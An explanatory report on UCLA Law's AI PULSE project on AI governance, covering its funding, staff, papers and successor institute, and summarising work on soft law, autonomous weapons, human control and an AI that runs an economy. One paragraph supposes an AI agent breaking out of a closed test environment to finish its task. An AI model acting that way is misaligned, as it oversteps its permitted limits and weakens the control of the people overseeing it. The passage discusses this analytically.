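# AI PULSE: UCLA School of Law's project on AI governance

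## What was AI PULSE, who paid for it, and is it still active?

AI PULSE was a research project on artificial intelligence (AI), law and policy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) School of Law. It began in 2017 with a gift of about $1.5 million, hired research fellows, held a workshop and a summer institute, and published 18 papers between March 2019 and March 2020. The project was part of the older Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE).

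PULSE dates from 2009. Its members study how scientific findings come to count as facts in law and policy. *The Science of Solid Policy*, the program's page on the UCLA Law website, gives as examples forensic evidence, psychological research on implicit bias and what it means for discrimination law, and the role of science in disputes over climate change. AI PULSE came later as one of the program's projects. AI PULSE was also the name of the project's website and its series of papers.

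The project studied AI governance, which means the rules, institutions and habits by which people steer the development and use of AI and limit its harms. This includes statutes, regulators and courts, as well as arrangements without the force of law, such as technical standards and companies' own commitments. The project's leaders and fellows used the term in this broad sense. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) wrote that they wanted to inform decisions both in existing legal and regulatory settings and in new kinds of institution.

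### The gift

The money came from a grant recommended by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose main funding partners were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, lists a gift of $1,536,222, dated May 2017. Helen Toner investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. Two UCLA law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, were to lead the work. They planned to spend the money on two research fellows, each employed for three years, and on academic papers and gatherings about AI governance. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists the same gift in its own records, under the same title and for the same amount.

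The funder and recipients described its purpose somewhat differently. Open Philanthropy wrote about governance and policy issues around "advanced artificial intelligence" and filed the gift under its work on potential risks from it. Parson, in the announcement that UCLA Law still carries, called the project "a much-needed inquiry into the effects of so-called transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. He expected broad changes that nobody had yet fully imagined, and wanted scholars to work out how the law must adapt. Re spoke about unexamined questions of law and new technologies, and about getting students involved in them.

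These purposes are compatible, but the difference in emphasis affected the research. The funder was concerned with the risks of advanced AI, but the project it paid for left the most extreme of those risks mainly to others. By 2019 the project's leaders had decided to focus on issues between AI's present problems and threats to human survival, because they thought many people were already working on those two areas.

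The gift is easily confused with another that Open Philanthropy had recommended two months earlier. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA — Climate Engineering Governance* (2017) records $776,095, awarded in March 2017, for research and meetings on the governance of climate engineering, which is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. That grant also went to UCLA School of Law for work led by Parson, and also included a plan to hire fellows for three years ("one or two" this time). The two grants total about $2.3 million, but only the larger one was for AI.

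Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said that its mission was unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In the same announcement, it justified funding this sort of work by arguing that private competition leaves safety and governance short of money, because companies at the frontier of AI collect the rewards of new capabilities quickly, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. This was its reasoning in 2025 and may not be exactly what persuaded it eight years earlier.

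### The people

Parson is a professor of environmental law who came to AI through the study of technological risk. In a 2019 interview with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), *UCLA professor & co-organizer talks first Summer Institute*, he said his background was in environment and energy policy, but some scientific and technical training had left him with a lasting interest in what technology does, what makes it change, and how societies can get the benefits while limiting the harms. He called AI "the weirdest technology in the world" because its boundaries are so fuzzy that nobody knows quite what it is. He said the AI project grew out of a longer-standing activity at the law school and aimed to find a disciplined way to think about impacts five, ten or twenty years out.

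Re works on constitutional law, federal courts and criminal procedure. In 2017 he was an assistant professor and a faculty co-director of PULSE. The other co-director was Jennifer Mnookin, who had co-founded the program and was dean of the law school. Mnookin publicly welcomed the gift, but her role was in the parent program. UCLA Law (2019) named Re and Parson as the people overseeing AI PULSE.

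The project's two known fellows, Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide, were both lawyers and wrote the introduction to the first set of papers with Parson and Re. Solow-Niederman held the fellowship from 2017 to 2019, according to her CV, and so left before the three years in the original plan were up. Zeide was still taking part in July 2019, when she briefed the summer institute on the use of predictive analytics in education and employment.

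Of these five people, only Parson remains at UCLA. He holds a named chair in environmental law and is faculty director of the school's Emmett Institute on Climate Change and the Environment, and the law school presents him to journalists chiefly as an authority on climate engineering. Re moved to the University of Virginia in 2020 and later joined the Harvard faculty on 1 July. The year must have been 2025, since Harvard Law School's *Richard Re, an expert in federal courts, constitutional law and criminal procedure* lists him as a visitor in 2024–25. Mnookin led the University of Wisconsin–Madison from 2022 to 2026 and became president of Columbia University on 1 July 2026, according to Columbia University's *Jennifer Mnookin*. Solow-Niederman has taught at George Washington University since August 2023. Zeide is an assistant professor at Nebraska, and University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Elana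 Zeide* lists her UCLA fellowship as a previous post.

### From the gift to the last paper

Nearly two years passed between the gift and the first publications. The fellows were at work in the meantime, and Solow-Niederman's curriculum vitae lists a working meeting at UCLA in February 2018 on "explainability", the problem of finding out why an algorithm produced a particular result, and a PULSE workshop on AI and law enforcement in March 2019. The gift was meant to support events like these, but the curriculum vitae does not tie either one to it, and neither produced a set of papers in the AI PULSE series.

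Papers from a 2018 workshop, "AI in Strategic Context", formed the opening collection of the project's website, which UCLA Law announced on 12 March 2019. The project also sponsored the Summer Institute on AI and Society in Edmonton, Canada, jointly with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, 2019) reports that the institute's 80 participants divided into eight groups to work on projects of their own choosing.

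The dates of the papers in the table come from eScholarship, the University of California's open-access repository.

| Date | Event | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy recommends the gift | |
| 2018 | Workshop, "AI in Strategic Context" | |
| 8 March 2019 | Papers from the workshop | 8 |
| 12 March 2019 | UCLA announces the website | |
| 21–24 July 2019 | Summer Institute in Edmonton | |
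| 26 September 2019 | Papers from the Summer Institute | 9 |
| 16 March 2020 | "Max", Parson's thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy | 1 |
| | **Total** | **18** |

Each of the two large batches includes an introduction by the organisers. The workshop therefore produced seven papers on particular subjects, ranging from autonomous weapons to what the history of genetically modified crops can teach regulators of AI. The Summer Institute produced eight, one for each group. "Max" stands alone, with Parson as its only author. (The dates are those of the repository and can be off by a few weeks: the cover sheet of the workshop introduction has 8 February 2019, a month earlier than the repository's feed.)

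So the whole series appeared within about a year, which was probably not the original plan. When UCLA launched the website, it described the site as a platform for scholarship on AI law and policy and invited other authors to get in touch about publishing there. Yet all 18 papers in the repository came either from the project's own two events or from Parson.

### Is it still active?

Judging by its publications, AI PULSE has been inactive since spring 2020. The repository's feed, as of 17 June 2026, contains nothing later than "Max", and the collection's eScholarship page, *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)*, shows 18 publications from 2019 to 2020.

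UCLA's web pages, however, suggest at first sight that AI PULSE is still active. As of August 2026, UCLA Law still described it in the present tense, as a project that "promotes accessible, cutting-edge scholarship on AI law and policy", and still listed Zeide as its fellow in AI. In April 2026, UCLA Samueli School of Engineering's *Institute for Technology, Law & Policy* listed AI PULSE among the university's current programs on technology and policy.

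I would not be right to lean on either page, however.

The law school's page reproduces the 2017 announcement, which describes Re as an assistant professor at UCLA and Mnookin as its dean. Both left long ago. Zeide's own university treats her fellowship as over. Nobody has rewritten the page, so it is poor evidence of what anyone is doing now. UCLA's more recent writing about AI does not mention the project. In June 2026, UCLA Law summarized its work on technology law and described PULSE as a program on new technologies and admissible evidence, without mentioning AI PULSE.

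It is less certain whether the project's website, aipulse.org, still works. eScholarship's *About The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)* refers readers to it for more information, and the repository's entry for *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* gives an address on the site as the place of publication, but neither link is evidence that it does. The papers do not depend on the site, because the repository keeps its own copies. These still get some use, with eScholarship logging 557 requests in the first four months of 2025 for the most popular, Gary Marchant's paper on "soft law" (standards and commitments that a government cannot directly enforce).

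UCLA does not appear to have announced the project's end, and there is no sign of a second grant for it from Open Philanthropy. The project probably wound down as its funding ran out and its people left. Three years of funding from May 2017 would have ended in May 2020, two months after the last paper. Solow-Niederman had left in 2019, and Re left in 2020. But this is an inference from dates. The fellowships may have started some months after the gift, and Parson could have continued related work outside the paper series.

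### The Institute for Technology, Law and Policy

In January 2020, before "Max" appeared, UCLA's law and engineering schools launched the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy to work on similar questions. Oruganti (2020), in *New institute explores implications of modern technology on public policy*, reported that its first co-directors would be Re and John Villasenor, a professor of electrical engineering. Re so helped lead both AI PULSE and the new institute, though only for a few months before moving to Virginia.

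Villasenor still co-directs the institute, now with the law professor Mark McKenna, and UCLA Law's *Engage With ITLP* lists Julia Powles as executive director. The institute has broader aims than AI PULSE. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists them as advancing research that connects technology and law, supporting students who want to enter the field, and helping teachers develop courses.

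Much of its current work on AI concerns harms that people already face. UCLA Law's *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution* describes a course in which students studied digital replicas, the imitations of a person's voice or likeness that anyone can now make from a few seconds of recording. The students asked whether the law protects performers, schoolchildren and others against them. Powles also leads research on young people's safety and privacy online and on data rights in professional sport and Hollywood. She plans further work on AI's energy demands and on cities full of autonomous vehicles, delivery robots and drones. UCLA Law's *ITLP Research Group*, a fortnightly seminar, also covers more theoretical questions. Its 2025–26 speakers include Shazeda Ahmed on the theory of value in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

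In practice, the institute has taken over from AI PULSE as the law school's main centre for work on AI. Re was not the only person connected with both. Solow-Niederman appeared on the institute's podcast in April 2020 and at one of its webinars in 2023. But UCLA has not described the institute as growing out of AI PULSE, and the engineering school lists them as separate programs. When the law school recently wanted to show that its interest in AI predated the headlines, it cited the founding of the institute in 2020 and did not mention AI PULSE, which had begun three years earlier.

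## Which effects of AI did the project study, and what came of its workshops?

AI PULSE focused on what its leaders called the mid-range impacts of AI. These impacts go beyond AI helping or replacing a doctor, driver or company board in decisions they already make, but they arise while people still largely control the technology. Some papers from the project's May 2018 workshop and its Summer Institute fall outside that range.

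### The middle range

Parson and colleagues argued for this focus in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, their introduction to the workshop papers. Most scholars, they wrote, were studying AI systems already in use or close to it, asking, for instance, who is liable when an AI-supported medical decision goes wrong, or how to protect privacy when companies combine large data sets. A smaller group was studying whether a superintelligent AI could threaten human survival. Effects between these two in size and timing received much less attention.

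In their introduction to the Summer Institute's papers, Parson and colleagues offered an explanation they admitted was a little glib. Philosophers and technical AI researchers are comfortable with speculation, and the most extreme possibilities suit elegant theory. Researchers in most other disciplines distrust speculation and want evidence, which can only come from the present or the past. This explanation is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible.

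The project's leaders looked for neglected questions and for ones where experience with energy, environmental and internet policy would help. They did not consider the two busy areas unimportant.

They separated the middle range from present concerns mainly by the scale and scope of what AI does. The AI products of 2019 fitted into decisions that somebody was already making. A program might advise a pharmacist or a stockbroker, or do part of a court's work. Parson and colleagues regarded this as an accident of history, since such products were the easiest to build and sell, and they saw no reason for AI to stop there. They described three ways in which it could go further:

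- AI could do something like an existing job, but on a scale that changes the effect, for example by taking power away from the people who now decide.
- AI could determine outcomes that no single person or organisation now decides. Markets, social norms and relations between states all produce results that nobody chose. An AI working at that level could turn such a result into a deliberate choice. Parson's later paper "Max", about an AI that runs an economy, explores this possibility.
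- AI could do things that nobody does at present, perhaps because no person could imagine them or carry them out.

If an outcome that nobody used to decide becomes a choice, someone may be held responsible for it, which is one reason for lawyers to be interested.

The introduction lists some possible effects. AI might coordinate production on a larger scale than any company does, or take over parts of legislating, administering and judging. It might shift power between individuals, companies and public bodies. It might give governments or movements much stronger ways to influence people, for purposes ranging from promoting healthier living to establishing a lasting dictatorship. Convincing fakes could weaken the shared beliefs democracy depends on.

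Parson and colleagues expected AI's first direct effects to be mainly beneficial, because companies usually sell things that people want. That reasoning is weaker when AI affects people other than the buyer and seller, or when governments use it for work that has no market. A company may care about such effects and still lack the knowledge or authority to deal with them.

The middle range includes only AI that remains under human control. People still develop and deploy it, and it does not act from a will of its own. The paper conceded that how much control people really have might be unclear in some cases.

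AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can be hard to place inside or outside the middle range. Suppose a company tells an agent to stay inside a closed test environment, but the agent breaks out because this helps it finish its task. The company built the agent, gave it the goal and can shut it down, but did not want the break-out and may learn of it only afterwards. The case probably still belongs in the middle range, because the agent is pursuing a task that people set and they keep substantial control over it. If the company could no longer stop the agent, the case would fall outside. The limit is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who studies mid-range impacts also needs to know something about how people lose control of AI.

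### Why the authors studied decisions

Nobody can observe the future effects of AI, and an algorithm's technical properties reveal only part of them, because the effects also depend on who builds and buys a system and how people adjust to it. Parson and colleagues therefore proposed to study decisions to develop, train, test and deploy AI, and the people and organisations that make them. They wanted to know each actor's interests, resources and responses to the others, which make up the "strategic context" of the title.

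They found that profit was only one of the companies' interests. Some leading companies were rich and secure enough to pay for research far from any product, and they had to satisfy researchers who were scarce and had their own ambitions. Several Chinese companies worked under some degree of government influence. Harm could therefore come from deliberate choices as well as accidents.

Parson and colleagues also drew on an older problem in the study of technology, associated with David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course fairly easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, many people have an interest in keeping the technology as it is, which makes change politically hard. Parson and colleagues treated this tension as real but not absolute.

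They expected AI to be a particularly difficult case. Its boundaries are vague, so legislators struggle to define what they are regulating. It can transform other technologies, as electricity did. Even experts often cannot explain how a system reached its result. Studying decisions gives researchers something to examine before the effects appear, though it does not remove the dilemma.

### The papers from the 2018 workshop

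The organisers asked the workshop's authors to write for readers outside their own disciplines and to speculate a little more than they would for their peers. Robert Lempert's essay on two possible futures is among the most speculative of the seven papers.

Three others, as Parson and colleagues summarise them, deal with bias, politics and culture. Natalie Ram argued that "one-shot learning", in which an algorithm learns from one or very few examples, could make AI more biased and harder to understand, and that trade secrecy is central to these harms. Davide Panagia argued that algorithms arrange relations among people and between people and things, which is a broader role than the tool of domination that critics on the left describe. Osonde Osoba argued that regulators in different parts of the world will keep coming into conflict because their regions have different "technocultures" around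 AI.

*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) analyses how cheap autonomous weapons may change the way states threaten each other. Any state gains from a successful bluff, so a threat is most convincing when making it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would not accept. A state is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* > 0, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value it places on the thing in dispute and *c* is its cost of war. Autonomous weapons reduce *c* for a strong state facing a weak one. The weak state then believes even a threat that took little sacrifice to make, because the strong state would lose little by carrying it out. But the strong state also risks little by making demands in private diplomacy, so the weak state learns little about its intentions from them. The strong state relies more on its reputation for following through, and defending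 that reputation can lead to war. A lower *c* also makes minor disputes worth fighting over. Much less changes between equals, since each side can still devastate the other and putting soldiers in danger remains a convincing signal. The argument is theoretical, and Sterbenz and Trager left its predictions about states' behaviour for later research to test.

Grotto (2019), in *Genetically Modified Organisms*, looked for lessons in an earlier technology. The abstract describes these organisms, in terms that would also fit AI, as a long-awaited invention, developed largely by American companies, which most scientists consider safe but some people fear could cause a global catastrophe. The United States and the European Union adopted very different policies on the same technology, so comparing them helps to show what politics contributed. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules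 that exempt some gene-edited plants from the older restrictions, which Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) describes as the most radical change in this area for three decades. Some of the difference that Grotto studied may therefore have been one of timing.

### Gary Marchant on soft law

In November 2017 Elon Musk called on governments to regulate AI as they regulate food, drugs, aircraft and cars. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, replied in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this was unlikely to happen soon. Marchant expected only scattered regulation of particular uses over the next few years.

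Marchant gave several reasons. AI cuts across industries and the responsibilities of government agencies. Many of the worries about it, such as unemployment and biased algorithms, fall outside the health, safety and environmental risks that regulators usually handle. AI also develops faster than agencies can write rules, which he called the "pacing problem", and nobody knew which risks would prove serious. Governments competing with each other also did not want to slow their own industries. He made an exception for a disaster, which might provoke a drastic and badly designed response.

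In the meantime soft law, which governments cannot directly enforce, would have to fill most of the gap. Marchant's examples included 14 standards then in preparation at the IEEE, a large engineering society, and the AI principles that Google announced in 2018. An organisation can adopt and revise such rules quickly, and they can apply across borders. But Marchant acknowledged that responsible companies comply while others ignore the rules, that the wording is often too vague to test, and that a company can use a code to look as if it is dealing with a problem when it is not.

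He thought others could supply some of the missing force:

- Insurers could refuse liability cover to companies without a programme for managing AI risks.
- Research funders and journals could insist that applicants and authors follow a code.
- The US Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that publicly promised to follow a code and then broke it, since this may be a deceptive business practice.
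- Courts could treat a failure to meet a well-known voluntary standard as evidence of negligence.

The number of codes was a separate problem, because a company could hardly tell which of them overlapped or conflicted. Marchant's remedy was a Governance Coordinating Committee, which he and Wallach had first proposed in 2015 (Wallach and Marchant 2018, *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*). The committee would collect existing programmes in one place, look for gaps and contradictions, warn of new problems, and score each programme against its stated goals, but it would not write rules of its own. It would also give interested parties a place to meet, serve as a trusted source for the press and public, and bring people together to negotiate solutions where no programme existed. Marchant left open who would fund and staff the committee and how it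 would earn trust. These are large omissions, because a committee that scores other people's programmes needs a reputation for independence, which its funding could easily damage.

The forecast held for some years. Marchant (2023) wrote in *Regulating Machine Learning* that soft law still made up most of the governance of AI. But in August 2024 the European Union brought into force its AI Act, the kind of comprehensive, binding law that Marchant had not expected for some time.

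However, the Act has not made soft law obsolete. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group issued in 2019. Marchant had predicted this kind of development, in which soft law gradually "hardens" into regulation. The Act also still relies on voluntary measures. Stanford Law School's *Trust Without Teeth* (2026) points out that one article requires authorities to encourage voluntary codes but does not require anyone to adopt them. Brando Benifei explained, at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026), that for the most advanced AI the Act works through a code of practice instead of detailed legal requirements.

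The pacing problem also remains. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that the technical standards and guidelines needed to apply the Act were arriving slowly. So Marchant underestimated how soon a major government would pass a general law on AI, but was largely right about how much would still depend on standards and codes. A binding law changes their role, because a public authority can now enforce some of the duties the codes help companies meet. Purely voluntary commitments still depend on the indirect pressures he listed.

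Gutierrez and Marchant have since presented a database of AI soft law in *How soft law is used in AI governance*. The database covers part of the first task Marchant had set for the committee. In a later essay, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant adapted Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others.

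### The Summer Institute

Participants at the Summer Institute in Edmonton chose the subjects and wrote together, whereas the workshop had collected papers from individual scholars. Another account gives the number of participants in Edmonton as 40, half the number Parson and colleagues reported.

The first day began with short briefings to give lawyers, computer scientists and others some shared basic knowledge. Speakers covered the technology, current controversies, ways of governing AI and its larger, longer-term effects. Richard Sutton, for example, explained reinforcement learning, and Marchant spoke on the limits of binding law. Then anyone, however junior, could propose a project. Participants heard twelve proposals and chose the eight they wanted to work on. The groups worked for a day and a half, reporting to everyone each half-day, and polished their drafts over the next few weeks.

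The organisers called this way of publishing "half-baked" and presented the papers as starting points for discussion. However, the repository's cover sheets for at least two of the papers are labelled "Peer reviewed", which could easily give readers a different impression.

Two groups happened to take opposite sides on how to turn broad ethical principles into something a developer can use. One group, which included Marchant, designed a scoring system that broke each principle into areas of concern, then into questions about practices an outsider could observe. Each answer received a number, and the weighted numbers added up to a score for the whole project. According to the abstract in eScholarship's *Recent uclalaw_pulse items* (2026), the first version measured a project's potential to protect human rights. The group warned that people might read too much precision into the score or use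 it to end a discussion early, but thought a concrete draft would get the discussion started.

The other group, which included the AI PULSE fellow Elana Zeide, examined the 2019 EU guidelines that later influenced the AI Act. In *From Shortcut to Sleight of Hand*, Rockwell, Black and colleagues (2019) rejected the accompanying checklist. They argued that checklists work in aviation because people know how an aircraft operates and what can go wrong, whereas nobody knows this well enough about the ethics of a new AI system. A company might hand the list to its lawyers, tick the boxes and believe it had dealt with the risks. They also doubted that a checklist would ever lead a company to abandon an attractive project, as a real ethical test sometimes must. They preferred the guidelines' broader "guiding questions", which encourage people to keep thinking.

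Much of this criticism also applies to the scoring system. Setting a minimum score below which a project must stop would answer the complaint that checklists never block anything. But somebody would have to choose the minimum and the weights, and those choices involve the same ethical disagreements that the score is supposed to help settle. The critics have the better argument against using either tool as proof of good conduct, but a weaker case against using one to start a discussion, which is the use its designers mainly defended.

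A third group asked how much people should control automated systems when mistakes are serious. Its paper, *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019), takes the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that a person contributes to the decision in more than a token way. The group set out to explain how to achieve such control, but decided that it first had to explain why anyone should want it.

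They found reasons on both sides. People can adapt to cases that a system's designers did not foresee. An automated system in Australia, for instance, often overestimated the debts of people whose incomes varied widely. People also make different mistakes from machines, so each can catch some of the other's errors, which is one reason airliners still have pilots. Some decisions, such as criminal sentences, seem to call for human moral judgement even where an algorithm predicts reoffending as well as an expert. If no person controls a system, it may be unclear who is legally responsible for the harm it does.

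Human control also has drawbacks. People can be biased or careless, pilots cause many accidents, and their skills fade when the autopilot does most of the flying. One of the group's examples is a network of self-driving cars that cross an intersection at high speed. Each car must be able to predict what the others will do. If a passenger can take over, every car must allow for this, which makes the whole system slower or less safe, even if the passenger makes a good decision.

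McCoy and colleagues concluded that the right balance depends on the setting, but did not offer a way to find it. Their example is still relevant to the project's idea of a middle range, which includes AI that runs larger and more closely connected systems under human control. Human control has the greatest drawbacks in those systems.

The other groups produced more varied work. One wrote a mock press release for Mob.ly, an imaginary navigation app that reduces the mental effort of driving. It makes the point that navigation apps save drivers time but send traffic through quiet streets, because nobody programmed them to place any value on those streets. *AI Without Math* explains basic concepts without formulas to readers such as judges and journalists. *Siri Humphrey* considers whether AI could replace the officials who advise ministers, and concludes that it could gather and summarise information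 but should otherwise assist human advisers. *AI & Agency* collects short essays on what it means to act, and the remaining paper is about whether AI could bring about social progress.

### How many people read the papers?

Marchant's paper on soft law received 557 requests in the first four months of 2025, about 40 percent of the 1,378 for the whole series, according to eScholarship's *History by Item for January through April, 2025*. *AI & Agency* came second with 153. The critique of the EU checklist received 15, even though the guidelines it criticised had by then helped to shape a binding law.

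eScholarship (2026) counts a request whenever somebody views a paper's record or downloads the paper, so a request doesn't always mean that somebody read the paper. It describes the totals as approximate because its filters cannot remove all automated traffic. eScholarship's *Breakdown by Item for September through December, 2024* lists 595 requests but only 79 downloads for Marchant's paper. Some people may have read it in their browsers without downloading it, so the number of readers could be well above 79.

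The repository does not identify readers, so the figures cannot show whether they were students, officials or people who arrived by accident. eScholarship's list of referring sites, *History by Referrer for January through April, 2025*, offers only slight clues. It records 22 visits from the site of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and 18 from Wikipedia. The figures also exclude anyone who read the papers on the project's own website, where most of them first appeared.

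## Could an AI run the economy better than markets?

Governments that planned whole economies in the twentieth century mostly did it badly, with chronic shortages of some goods and surpluses of others. In *Max*, Parson (2020) asked whether a powerful AI, which he calls Max, could do the job well, perhaps better than markets. The version he came to prefer leaves markets running and corrects their prices, so it is more like a very thorough regulator than a planner.

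### The old argument about planning

Opponents of central planning objected that it would violate people's liberty and that the state would not be competent to do it. Parson concentrated on competence, because better technology could make the state capable of planning.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in the early 1920s that planners need prices to tell what things are worth, and that only buying and selling can produce those prices. In the 1930s Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They would set a price for each input, then raise it in a shortage or lower it in a surplus until supply matched demand. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that the necessary facts were too many, too local and too quick to change for any planner to keep up with. Parson's example of such a fact is a shop selling yesterday's muffins at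 half price. Lange's final reply, published in 1967 after his death, was that computers had made the problem easy.

Parson thought nobody could settle this debate, since both sides were guessing about future technology. He reopened it because machine learning had improved, there was far more data, and firms such as Amazon were already using algorithms to coordinate huge operations.

Economists still disagree about what Hayek's objection was. Parson treats it mainly as a problem of scale, which machines might overcome. In *Markets and Machines*, Peter Boettke, an economist at George Mason University, and Gabriel Giguère of the MEI, a Canadian think tank, argue that Hayek's deeper point was that the relevant data do not exist until people trade. Computing power can help a planner process data, but it cannot supply data that nobody has created yet.

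### What Parson assumed

Max has unlimited free computing power and can solve any well-defined problem involving billions of people and goods, but it does not have unlimited data. Parson thought he could ignore the limits of computers for the sake of argument, but not the difficulty of getting information out of people and firms.

His other assumptions keep the imagined world fairly close to the present one:

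- People choose for themselves what to consume. Parson valued this freedom for its own sake, and the choices also tell Max what people want.
- Goods are still scarce, so there is still money. Even perfect factories could not give everybody the things people value as marks of status.
- People still work, though far fewer than today.
- Firms still exist, with human managers or separate AIs in charge, and Max deals only with what happens outside them.

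### Three designs

Quantity Max works like an old planning office. It assigns each firm its inputs and an output quota, and the totals always match. Parson rejected it because managers have information about their firms that Max lacks, and they have their own interests. A manager can meet the quota and still cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat staff. Max could give managers tighter orders, but that would leave little reason to have managers. Faster computers would not help, because the problem is the managers' incentives.

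Price Max sets the price of everything firms buy and sell but lets the firms run themselves. A manager who finds a cheaper input or makes a better product earns more profit, which removes much of the incentive problem. But Max now has to work out every price from data about resources, technologies and tastes. If it did this perfectly, it would mostly arrive at the prices a market would have produced. Parson compared this to the character in a Borges story who independently writes *Don Quixote*.

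Under Pigovian Max, buyers and sellers settle on a price as they do now, and before they commit, Max adds a tax or subsidy for any externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the deal. Taxes of this kind are named after the economist A. C. Pigou. Fossil fuels would cost more, and goods that spread health or knowledge would cost less. Max could apply the adjustments at each stage of production, much as governments collect value-added tax. Parson expected that a fairly small number of goods might account for most of the external harm and benefit, in which case most purchases would look much as they do today.

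### An illustration with numbers

In a hypothetical example, a product sells for $100, the seller would accept as little as $90, and each sale does $30 of harm to other people.

One buyer thinks the product is worth $115. At the market price, the buyer gains $15 and the seller gains $10, but other people lose $30, so the sale leaves people $5 worse off overall. Max adds a tax of $30. Even if the seller drops the price to $90, the buyer would have to pay $120 with the tax, so the sale does not happen.

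Another buyer, who thinks it is worth $150, pays $130 including the tax and gains $20, while the seller still gains $10. The sale goes ahead, as it should, because it benefits the buyer and seller more than it costs everybody else.

Parson also saw a way for Max to raise ordinary tax revenue. In the second sale, buyer and seller share a gain of $30 after the tax on the harm. Suppose Max takes $12 of this and splits the rest equally. The buyer pays $141, the seller keeps $99, and each is still $9 better off. A flat tax of $12 on every sale would prevent any sale with a shared gain of less than $12, a loss of trade that economists call a deadweight loss. Max avoids this by taking only part of the gain from each sale.

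But to do this, Max must know that the buyer would have paid $150 and the seller would have accepted $90, and it can't learn either from the market price of $100. The tax on shared gains needs much more intrusive data than the tax on harm. Parson accepted that this tax would require aggressive scrutiny of individual preferences. Buyers and sellers would also have good reason to hide how much they stood to gain.

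### Data, gaming and monopoly

Parson was fairly confident about data from firms, because companies already run large supply chains by algorithm and so must have data good enough for their own purposes. An economy-wide system would need firms to share that data honestly, which is harder, especially for "tacit knowledge", or skill that people have but cannot put into words. He assumed that sensors, well-designed incentives and penalties for lying could keep the problem manageable, but admitted that others might dispute this.

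Pigovian Max needs less of this information, but it depends on the first price being genuine. People who know that an adjustment is coming may bargain less hard or rig the starting price. Some may never begin a deal that only a subsidy would make attractive. Parson proposed that Max check some prices by calculating them independently. Max would then have to do some of Price Max's work, and would have to do more of it if more people gamed the system.

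Max would also deal with market power, a firm's ability to keep prices high because it faces little competition. It would do this mainly by taking away "rents", which are profits beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. Regulators already do something similar with electricity networks and other natural monopolies, and Max would do it to any firm with large rents. Parson was less sure about internet platforms that give away services in exchange for personal data, because those services have no price to correct.

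If Max takes away large profits, people will need another reason to invent things. For small novelties, Max could adjust prices slightly to encourage variety and tell producers about unmet demand. It could reward larger inventions with wages, prizes or a premium on each use instead of patents. Max might also do research itself, though Parson worried that a flood of machine-made work could discourage human creators. He also thought that frustration drives some social change, and that a system that satisfied everybody smoothly might remove that frustration.

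### Work, liberty and the definition of welfare

With so few people working, society would need some way other than wages to distribute income, which Parson did not specify. He argued that if losing a job were no longer a catastrophe, employers could not treat workers as badly, because workers could afford to leave. He provisionally kept Pigovian Max out of wage bargaining.

Max could still count workers' misery as an externality and tax firms with abusive managers. This is one of the more attractive ideas in the paper, but Parson also saw a risk in it. Many kinds of behaviour make other people unhappy, so a future government might also tax grumpy people or those with unpopular religious beliefs, and a system that prices each transaction individually could do so very precisely.

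Colleagues who had lived under the Soviet Union or similar states, or whose families had, told Parson that Max would amount to tyranny or lead to it. He replied that Pigovian Max resembles a very elaborate sales tax, and that liberal democracies already permit sales taxes. He accepted that it would eliminate some products and businesses. People would therefore need explanations of its decisions, independent review and, in some cases, compensation.

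Somebody must also decide what Max is trying to achieve. If it only corrected clear market failures, it might manage without a full definition of social welfare. If it also charged poor buyers less, as Parson thought it could, it would need one. He suggested that a personal AI assistant, "Mini-Max", could learn what each person values on reflection and pass on only what Max needs. Max would then add up everyone's welfare using four settings:

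- how much extra weight to give people who are worse off
- how much the future counts against the present
- how cautious to be about uncertain outcomes
- how much material consumption counts against things like a healthy environment

A legislature, an election or a jury of randomly selected citizens could choose these four settings. Parson hoped that a short list would give lobbyists little room to win favours. He still regarded capture as the greatest danger, since anyone who could influence Max's decisions even slightly would gain enormous power, and turning the settings into prices would take many obscure technical steps.

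The four settings also don't determine which effects on other people count as externalities. Taxes on grumpiness or religion would result from that decision, so a public that controlled all four settings would still not control the part of the system Parson had most reason to fear.

### What he concluded

Parson found nothing that made Pigovian Max impossible, given his assumptions, but he did not think it likely. A country could adopt it outright, though probably only after a severe economic crisis. Small communities or state-owned enterprises could try it first. A government could also take over planning systems that dominant companies had built for themselves, a step he recognised would be close to a revolution.

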